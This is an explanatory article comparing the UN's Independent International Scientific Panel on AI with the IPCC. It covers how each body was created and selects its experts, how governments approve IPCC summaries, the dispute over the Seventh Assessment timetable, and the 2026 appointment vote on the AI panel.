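# The UN's Scientific Panel on AI Compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

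## The two bodies and how they came to be compared

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI panel) is a group of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence for the member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel published its first work, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026. Journalists, researchers and UN staff have likened the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has given governments a shared account of climate science for more than three decades. They mean different things by the comparison, and some of their claims are much better supported than others.

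### Scientific assessments and the IPCC

Both bodies write scientific assessments, which are reports that judge what existing research shows, for people who must decide something. Their authors do no new research. They weigh published studies against one another and set out how far the evidence supports each conclusion. Any government could ask its own advisers for this, but governments commission an assessment together when a problem crosses borders and they would otherwise start negotiating from different versions of the facts. A 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment made this case for AI by pointing to climate change, where collective action built on a shared scientific picture.

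The UN has separated judging evidence from making rules since the 1950s. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the practice to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee only evaluates the evidence on radiation. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to write safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think this separation has kept the committee credible through decades of geopolitical tension. That is plausible, though their main evidence is that the committee has lasted.

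The IPCC is the best-known body of its kind. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded it in 1988, according to *A simple climate change model for the concerned public*. Its members are 195 governments. Thousands of scientists draft its reports, while its secretariat has only 10 to 12 staff, according to *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*. Each main report comes with a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's assessments with providing the scientific basis for the UN climate convention and later the Paris Agreement, and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. This record made it an obvious model to copy.

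### Calls for an "IPCC for AI", 2018 to 2023

France and Canada made the first serious attempt to create an international panel on AI. President Emmanuel Macron proposed one in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau joined him in a statement that June. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the two countries announced a mandate for the panel at a G7 conference in December 2018. That same month, Miailhe (2018), co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued for the plan in *AI & Global Governance*. Miailhe saw AI as resembling climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and wanted a solid base of facts against which to measure progress. Miailhe also listed ways the new body should improve on the IPCC. It should state its certainty more precisely,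 since critics had called the IPCC's statements of certainty imprecise. It should also handle "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals) more strictly, since in AI this ranges from reports by national academies to scaremongering.

However, the mandate that Canada's Prime Minister published looks rather different from the IPCC's. The mission of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. A climate panel with a mission to guide the adoption of solar power would also differ from the IPCC. The AI panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them.

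This left the plan open to an objection from Chivot, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*. Chivot accepted that the IPCC model may suit climate research, where there is an objective truth to find, but argued that no panel of experts could settle ethical questions about how AI changes society, or tell countries how much economic disruption to accept in return for technical progress. The objection is strong against a panel with values written into its mission. It is weaker against a panel that only reviews evidence, because research can answer many questions about AI, such as how often a system makes errors or what happens to employment after firms adopt it.

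The plan then shrank, and within about a year its sponsors had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that six of the G7 countries backed it while the United States was holding out, though the United States later joined. Meanwhile, the idea of copying the IPCC had spread beyond the two governments. *Making Sense of AI* (2019), a policy paper from the Swiss think tank foraus, considered an IPCC-style body as a way to fill several gaps at once, including monitoring and forecasting technical progress.

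Interest revived after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a global AI observatory and named the IPCC as the existing model. Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published two weeks before the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The panel would gather existing knowledge about AI systems and their likely development, but would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals. Suleyman and Schmidt said it would work in the same way as the IPCC, with computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". However, the IPCC's members are governments, and their delegates approve its summaries. The proposal shared the IPCC's purpose but left out much of how it runs.

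*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. This intergovernmental body would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The paper's eleven authors came from universities and from the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN AI panel. They thought the commission was needed because experts disagreed deeply, even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and because some dangers might call for international action before they materialised. States could hardly prepare for those dangers, they argued, without a widely accepted account of where the technology was heading.

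Ho and colleagues also doubted that the IPCC model would suit AI. They wrote that 234 scientists from 66 countries had produced a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They saw this as a political problem too. A robust scientific discipline helps protect the work from states' interests when member states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, and AI had no such discipline. Wide geographic representation would make the commission more legitimate but might make a meaningful consensus harder to reach. They concluded that the commission's aim was worthwhile but that it might fail, and that the pace of AI might call for advisory panels with less institutional weight and political authority. The research literature has grown since they wrote in mid-2023, but their worry about who nominates the experts is less tied to that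 date.

### How the UN AI panel came about

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries and twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. The first recommendation in its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was an international scientific panel. The members gave two reasons for putting the panel at the UN. The first was that a few companies with expensive laboratories knew far more about AI than everyone else did. The second was that most countries had no part in existing efforts, and 118 belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The members wanted the panel to produce an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

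Governments took up the idea within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to its wider Pact for the Future. In it the Assembly decided to establish a scientific panel and to start a yearly UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Settling the terms took another eleven months, until the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. Guterres announced 40 names for the panel on 4 February 2026 and told reporters that the experts would help to separate "science from slop" (Lennon, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres, unveiling recommendations*). The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February, this time in a recorded vote. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa,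 a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), charges the members with issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The mandate excludes military AI. The members must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which should inform policy choices without recommending one. They may also write thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single issues, but the resolution leaves out the quarterly digests that the Advisory Body wanted. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, taking no instructions from a government or employer. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue and may brief the General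 Assembly up to twice a year.

The UN AI panel's funding and future are less secure than the IPCC's. The Secretary-General has to provide staff support "within existing resources", which voluntary contributions may supplement. The United Nations calls the panel a standing mechanism on its website, and the resolution sets no end date. But the General Assembly reserved the right to decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session. That session opens in 2027, when the first members will be about halfway through their terms.

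The panel kept to its timetable. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* says the preliminary report was dated 1 July 2026 and presented to the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July.

### Same purpose or same design

The comparison with the IPCC came from people around the process, starting with the Advisory Body. Its members cited the IPCC and the atomic radiation committee as precedents to learn from, and expected the scientific panel and the policy dialogue to relate to each other much as the IPCC relates to the UN climate conference. Neither Resolution 79/325 nor the long list of questions and answers on the UN AI panel's website mentions the IPCC.

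In a December 2025 brief, Lucia Velasco and colleagues wrote that people had "often" compared the two bodies. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the UN AI panel's secretariat, so this is close to an insider's view. The brief also notes that the UN AI panel reports annually, while the IPCC publishes assessments every five to seven years. After the appointments, ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, called the new body similar to the IPCC in that it aims to offer reliable, unbiased assessments. Elizabeth Gibney also likened the two in a *Nature* news article. SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, made the comparison more boldly, describing the UN AI panel as "aiming to be to AI what" the IPCC is to global warming. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and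 Governance*, both critics and supporters have called the panel an IPCC for AI.

Comparisons of the UN AI panel with the IPCC mix two claims. The weaker claim is that the two bodies have the same purpose, which is to tell governments what the research shows so that they can argue about policy from common facts. The stronger claim is that they have the same design, in which case lessons about the IPCC's strengths and failings should also apply to the AI panel.

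ELLIS made only the weak claim, which is sound because both bodies review existing research and do none of their own. Ho and colleagues had suggested that an AI commission adopt the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", and the General Assembly chose almost the same phrase for its panel.

The strong claim fails on membership, since the IPCC's members are governments and the UN AI panel's are individuals. Hardly anyone states the claim outright, but some arguments assume it. AFP's phrase is about standing, and the IPCC's standing with governments comes partly from their role in its work. Velasco and colleagues say that line-by-line approval secures the political support of all 195 member governments. Resolution 79/325 gives governments no such role in the UN AI panel's text, so they may find its reports easier to disown. ELLIS lists its four researchers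 on the UN AI panel as "representing" Finland, Germany, Egypt and Poland, although they serve as individuals.

Critics make the same mistake. AEI's paper argues that international institutions built on representation and consensus cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology. That is a reasonable worry about the IPCC, and perhaps about the Global Dialogue, where governments are represented. It is much less clear that it applies to the Scientific Panel, whose 40 members can meet and write without consulting any government.

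The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), submitted while governments were still negotiating, proposed an Advisory Council that would approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The submission acknowledged that this might differ from the IPCC's practice. The General Assembly created no such council and left voting out of the resolution. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks the UN AI panel can give governments a shared basis of evidence only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. That balance depends on details such as how reports are approved.

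The two designs therefore need comparing part by part. The first question is whether governments belong to the body and approve what it publishes. The second is who picks the experts and whom those experts are independent of, given that companies hold so much of the knowledge about AI. The comparison also needs to cover what counts as consensus when the research is young, how often the body should report, since frequent reports can be superficial and infrequent ones out of date, and whether anything obliges governments to use the reports.

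## What "intergovernmental" means: how the IPCC makes a report

A body is intergovernmental when its members are governments. The IPCC's members are countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, under procedures last amended in October 2013 (IPCC, 2013). The scientists who write the reports are not members. They work as volunteers, according to the Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker organisation that observes IPCC meetings.

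The IPCC is intergovernmental in the sense that governments make decisions throughout the process of producing a report. They decide whether there will be a report, what it will cover, when it will come out and how to word its summary. Governments also founded the UN AI panel and appointed its experts, but that does not make it intergovernmental in this sense, because its members decide among themselves what to write.

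### The plenary, the Bureau and the working groups

Government delegates meet in plenary about twice a year. According to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, these meetings are where they make all major decisions about the organisation and its work. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can delay a decision that most others want.

Delegates also elect the Bureau, a group of experts who steer the work between plenaries. Three working groups divide the subject. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each produces one volume of an assessment, and a shorter synthesis report then brings the volumes together.

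The term "working group" can mislead because it is used for two different sets of people. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the AI researcher Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should borrow from the IPCC. The paper describes the IPCC's working groups as scientists who meet repeatedly and argue until they agree. In the IPCC's procedures, though, a "Session of a Working Group" is a meeting of government representatives, so a news report that Working Group III has approved a summary means that governments approved it.

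### From outline to accepted report

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to go ahead, and agrees the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget. This lets governments shape a report before writing begins, though the step gets less attention than line-by-line approval. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed references to fossil fuels at this stage.

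Governments can also use the approved outline later to object to a chapter they dislike. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, recalls that during the Second Assessment, in the mid-1990s, Switzerland protested against a chapter that was not in the approved outline. It covered models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the benefits. According to Tol, an economist who bases parts of the paper on first-hand observation, Swiss officials admitted in private that procedure was not their real concern. They disliked the models because the results seemed to dictate what carbon tax governments should set. The chapter stayed in the report.

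Once there is an outline, governments, observer organisations and the Bureaus of the working groups nominate experts. The relevant working group's Bureau then selects the authors. It can also choose experts it knows from their publications, even if nobody nominated them, so governments influence the pool of candidates but don't control the selection. The Bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before. Author teams should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more.

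Coordinating lead authors run the chapters, lead authors write them, and contributing authors help with particular points. In *IPCC report writing process*, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the first volume of the Fifth Assessment. The 234 scientists and 14,000 papers that Ho and colleagues cited are for the first volume of the Sixth Assessment.

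The authors' first draft goes to expert reviewers, who normally get eight weeks. Governments receive this draft for information only. The second draft and a draft of the Summary for Policymakers then go to experts and governments together for at least eight weeks. Each government sends back one combined set of comments. Review editors, who cannot oversee material they wrote, help the authors deal with the comments. Only the summary then goes back to governments for another round of written comments. After the plenary accepts the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check what a government asked for in writing and whether it got it.

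The IPCC has three words for what governments do with the finished text. *Approval* means that delegates have discussed and agreed it line by line, as they do with every Summary for Policymakers. *Adoption* means that they have endorsed it section by section, roughly a page or less at a time, as they do with the longer, 30-to-50-page part of a synthesis report. *Acceptance* means that they agree the text gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject, without going through the wording.

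Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports but only accept the working groups' full volumes, whose covers must carry the words "not approved in detail". Delegates to the working group approve its summary first, and the plenary then accepts it. The plenary can note substantial disagreements, but it cannot change the wording, because every government had the chance to take part in the working group's meeting.

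### What governments can change in a summary

A finding from the Fifth Assessment shows what can happen during approval. Since the early 1990s, economists had used game theory to study climate treaties. Each country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts even if it makes none itself, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and no world government can compel them to act. The economists predicted that countries would struggle to agree on binding targets, and two decades of negotiations had confirmed this.

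According to Tol, the penultimate draft of the summary set out this research with "stark clarity and brevity". Citing accounts by the economist Robert Stavins, he writes that it "did not survive contact with government representatives" at the 2014 approval session. The missing passage was highly relevant to policy, because at talks in Lima that December, governments gave up on negotiating binding targets and turned to voluntary pledges.

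Delegates had no such power over the chapter behind the summary, because the procedures make the lead authors responsible for the content of chapters. They also could not have replaced the finding with its opposite. An approved summary must be consistent with the facts in the full report, and delegates are supposed to consult the coordinating lead authors about this. But the rule leaves governments a lot of room, since a summary can omit an awkward finding or state it vaguely and still be consistent with the report.

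The summary can also affect the chapters in one way. After delegates accept a volume, its authors may have to edit the chapters to match the summary that governments approved. They have to list these edits in writing, which makes it hard to make a change unnoticed.

Governments can also publicly reject a chapter they cannot remove. In the Second Assessment, economists valued risks to human health by how much people would pay to reduce them. Richer people can pay more, so their lives appeared to be worth more. The governments of poorer countries, particularly India's, objected. The IPCC published the chapter anyway, but governments disowned it in the summary. Tol thinks the Bureau should have defended the academic literature. However, putting a money value on a life involves a moral judgement, and governments reasonably refused to endorse one as a scientific finding.

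Tol is a critic of the IPCC, and these examples come from economics and politics, where the research often reflects badly on governments or recommends what they should do. Physical science can fare better. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, quotes the opening of the Sixth Assessment's final summary in its *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023): human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming". Saudi Arabia and Russia belong to the IPCC, and a summary that needs line-by-line agreement could not easily have opened that way over their objections.

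Sentences like this are the main argument for government approval. The Friends World Committee for Consultation thinks that governments create "a line of accountability" when they discuss and adopt a summary. A government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to call it wrong at the next round of climate talks. Bommasani also attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' deep involvement in choosing its experts and scope. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who value the process, and it is hard to separate the effect of approval from the effect of good science.

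Even Tol would not remove governments altogether. One of the paper's suggestions is to hand control of the IPCC to national research and higher education authorities, which would presumably have less climate policy to defend. The UN AI panel goes further, since its members don't have to ask any ministry before writing that a government's AI policy has failed.

### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment timetable

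Governments can also delay a report without changing its wording. The Seventh Assessment began in July 2023, and by December 2026 governments had still not agreed on when to publish its three main volumes. In every earlier assessment, they settled the dates within two years, according to an April 2026 *Q&A* by the climate news website Carbon Brief.

The dispute is about whether to finish all three volumes before the second "global stocktake" ends in November 2028. Countries hold a stocktake every five years under the Paris Agreement to review their collective progress. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want to meet that deadline. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted.

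At the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven proposals down to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists them for the Third World Network, a group of NGOs:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
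| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before the stocktake ends. Russia called Option 3, which draws on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, "the ideal one". The earliest and latest dates for the last volume are only ten months apart.

Supporters of a slower schedule say that developing countries need more time to review drafts, and that their researchers need more time to publish work for the assessment. They also object to tying the schedule to the stocktake. Saudi Arabia argued in Bangkok in March 2026 that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying evidence for the stocktake. Opponents reply that late reports are much less useful. The Netherlands said at the same meeting that missing the stocktake would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment.

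Both camps can find support in the rules. Under the procedures, the working groups' co-chairs should avoid, or at least minimise, overlap between government reviews of different reports, which favours a slower schedule. But as Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, pointed out in Lima in October 2025, the rules also call for coordinating sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible".

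The faster schedule, option 1, would be tight but has precedent. By Carbon Brief's dates, it would take five years and two months from the start of the cycle to the last of the three volumes, compared with five years and one month for the Fourth Assessment and six years for the Fifth. However, Bomzan notes that the IPCC selected the authors for the current volumes only in August 2025, so they would have about three years to write them.

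Some people involved think the talk of inclusion is a cover. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, a former IPCC author described the opposition to a deadline as a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. The least developed countries presumably have the fewest people to review drafts, yet they mostly want the faster schedule, which counts against the slower camp.

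But the capacity problem is real. More than 30 African countries warned the secretariat that they would struggle to join an online meeting in December 2026, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. That seems the fairest reading, and it makes the dispute harder to settle, because questioning the slower camp's motives isn't enough to dismiss its case.

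For a long time the deadlock did little visible damage. Skea said in April 2026 that the science "has not been held up", because governments had approved the work one year at a time and the authors had kept drafting. However, one scientist said in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* that it was difficult to accept a nomination without knowing when the work would take place.

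In 2027 the competing schedules start to require different meetings, so the argument spread to the budget. Some countries objected to budget proposals that favoured a particular timetable. The Addis Ababa plenary ended with neither a schedule nor a budget, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting described a "serious funding crisis". Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat cannot spend even the money it already has.

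Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session. The IPCC announced in a press release that work could continue on all planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

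Governments can delay IPCC reports because the plenary controls schedules and money. They would keep this power even without line-by-line approval of summaries. Anyone who wants an IPCC for AI has to consider both powers, and the power to delay may be the more dangerous one for a subject that changes quickly. The UN AI panel is less exposed to delay because resolution 79/325 already requires a report every year, so no plenary has to agree on a date.

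The dispute is also indirect evidence that IPCC reports matter to governments, because they spent three years arguing over a few months. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that reports published in 2028 would put countries under "much higher pressure" to send ambitious messages in the stocktake, but did not expect the reports to change the interests behind countries' positions.

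Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a plenary in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If that still holds, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got one without the plenary agreeing to it.

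## Appointed as individuals: how the UN AI panel was chosen

Governments have no plenary through which to delay or reword the UN AI panel's reports, so their best chance to influence the reports comes when they decide who will write them.

### The legal status of the members

Members of the UN AI panel serve in a personal capacity. The UN has long had a legal category, "experts on mission", for people who work for it without joining its staff, such as the members of the International Law Commission. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) apply to experts whom the General Assembly appoints, even if they never sign a contract. The regulations predate the AI panel by more than twenty years, but its members fit this description.

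Experts on mission promise in a written declaration, witnessed by the Secretary-General or a representative, not to seek or accept instructions from "any Government or other source external to the Organization". They may not take gifts or payment from governments or private sources for their official work. If they own part of or help manage a business that could profit from their UN position, they must sell their stake or stay out of the matter that creates the conflict of interest. They have the legal immunities they need to do their work, which only the Secretary-General can waive.

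The promise covers only instructions from outside the UN. Experts also undertake to act with only the UN's interests in view. This is in tension with Bengio's description of the panel as independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself", in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, a transcript from June 2026. A declaration also cannot stop members from seeing AI as their government or employer does, so the panel's independence depends heavily on how they are selected.

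### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have in choosing the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes that the bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts, while countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The resolution appears to be a compromise. It asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, but did not define that phrase.

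The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), it sought specialists in AI itself, in applied fields such as health and agriculture, and in related subjects such as ethics and public policy. Candidates filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. The post is unpaid. Even people backed by a government were ineligible unless they applied themselves.

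The panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Guterres called this review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. It was presumably independent of governments, but the same three bodies also provide staff for the panel's secretariat.

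The UN General Assembly barred employees of the UN system from serving and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The other criteria left more to judgement. The Secretary-General had to look for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women, while taking into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

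The FAQ explains that the reviewers assessed everyone's expertise and that the other criteria were considered afterwards. It doesn't explain how a stronger publication record was weighed against coming from a region with no member yet, or how many of the 40 members were nominated by a government. At least two were. Mexico told the General Assembly that it had supported the nomination of the computer scientist Carlos Coello Coello, and Ukraine described the Russian member as Russia's nominee.

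### Who the 40 members are

The members have 37 nationalities, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. There are 19 women and 21 men. Most are academics, and most of those are computer scientists, judging by the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The exceptions include a philosopher of technology, two physicists, an expert on children's rights online, a former physician and Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel. A few work for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

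Some members work outside their country of nationality. Only two members are American, but at least five others have posts in the United States: a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, a national of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis, and an Italian who divides their time between Salesforce and Stanford. Four of the eight members from African countries hold academic posts in Europe or North America.

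The geographical balance still has some substance. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a cap on nationality can't do much about the concentration of AI research in a few rich countries. The cap on affiliation addresses that problem more directly, and the selectors seem to have gone up to its limit, since Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each.

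Like ELLIS, Desmarais (2026) treated nationality as representation, writing in the Euronews article *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Europe has "12 seats at the table" and the United States has "two representatives". Even the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prints a country under each member's name. That is understandable in a UN document, but it encourages readers to see the members as national delegates, when they are supposed to serve as scientists.

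### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly might have appointed the members by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. Guterres's list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote, but this is weak evidence of their views, since delegations miss votes for many reasons.

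The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

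The American objection is wrong as a description of the UN AI panel, whose mandate rules out even recommending policy. It is more plausible as a prediction, because some governments already want more from the panel than its mandate allows. China told the General Assembly that it looked forward to "analysis and recommendations". In June the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked the co-chairs whether their report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". If the members made such recommendations, the American objection would become much stronger.

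The United States' second complaint, which news reports mostly left out, was about the selection itself. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), Lovelace objected that the selection took place "behind closed doors", on a short timetable and without enough consultation. The complaint has some merit, since the call was open for just over five weeks and the General Assembly voted eight days after Guterres announced the names.

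However, Lovelace also said that governments had lacked time to find candidates "who would represent their core interests", which experts serving in a personal capacity are not supposed to do. Iran, which supported the panel, similarly said that the selection should be "intergovernmental in its nature". Both countries were asking for something closer to the role in nominations that developing countries had sought a year earlier and mostly failed to get.

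Supporters addressed the first complaint more than the second. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries needed impartial scientific guidance and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". The official text, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), recalls that the group wanted a transparent selection, but credits Guterres only with broad geographical representation.

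Spain, which with Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the resolution, answered the point about overreach most directly. Its delegate argued that AI makes countries depend on one another and so needs "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Spain also called the selection rigorous. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. It praised the list's balance and urged the panel's members to protect their independence, on which the panel's legitimacy would depend. The United States therefore had few allies on this question, even among countries that usually side with it.

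Ukraine's abstention shows a weakness in the procedure. The vote was on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other 39. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, citing close links to state institutions and a management job at a state-owned bank. The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

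### Who controls the choice of experts at the IPCC

In one respect, governments have more control over the choice of experts for the UN AI panel than for the IPCC. They appoint the panel's members themselves, whereas a working group's Bureau makes the final choice of IPCC authors.

| | UN AI panel | IPCC report authors |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts names forward | Applicants themselves; governments can also nominate | Governments, observer organisations and Bureaus |
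| Who selects | The Secretary-General, after a review by three UN bodies | The Bureau of the relevant working group |
| Who can refuse a name | The Secretary-General; the General Assembly voted only on the whole list | The Bureau |
| How many experts | 40 for every subject | 234 for the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment |

In practice, the General Assembly has little control over individual names. Rejecting the list would have left the panel with no members less than five months before its first report was due, and few governments would have wanted that because of objections to one or two people. Guterres and the UN officials who reviewed the applications made most of the choices. An IPCC Bureau has similar freedom, but its members are experts who answer to the governments that elected them.

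The panels differ more in how much say governments have after the appointments. A government that dislikes an IPCC author can still contest the summary line by line, but one that dislikes a member of the UN AI panel has no further say over that member's work until the General Assembly reviews the panel or the three-year term ends in February 2029. Governments can't recall their own nationals either. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, the two Americans on the panel, kept their places although the United States voted against the whole list.

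### What 40 people can cover

The panel's size is probably a more serious limit than the way governments chose it. The 234 scientists who wrote the first volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment drew on 14,000 papers, or about 60 per scientist. At that rate, the UN AI panel's 40 members could cover 2,400. This estimate is rough, because a short yearly report doesn't have to cite everything. But the 234 scientists wrote only one of the assessment's three volumes, while the AI panel's members have to cover the technology, its uses and its effects on society.

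They have divided the work among seven working groups:

- advances in AI science
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- jobs, productivity and economic development
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management practice, capacity building and reliability

If each member joined one group, the groups would average fewer than six people. Some subjects also seem to have few experts. The UN's biographies mention economics for only one member, Leslie Teo, a former chief economist at Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, though AI's effect on jobs is one of the questions governments most want answered. Other members may know more economics than their three-line biographies suggest.

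On such a small panel, a few members' interests can also shape what everyone writes about. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the report for emphasising the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk while treating the everyday harms of existing systems more thinly. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Because the panel didn't explain how it ranked its topics, they argue, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or just who happened to be on the panel, though they don't doubt anyone's integrity. That seems right, and it would be a smaller problem with several hundred authors, whose interests would be more likely to offset one another.

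Working groups don't fix this, since they divide the same 40 people into smaller units, but they have made it easier to work quickly. Bengio told the General Assembly that members could read every group's drafts and attend any group's meetings, and that a smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, met weekly to settle urgent questions. Most members had two or three meetings a week. A body of 40 can work this way, and the panel produced a report less than five months after its appointment. Hundreds of IPCC authors, spread over three volumes, would probably struggle to do the same.

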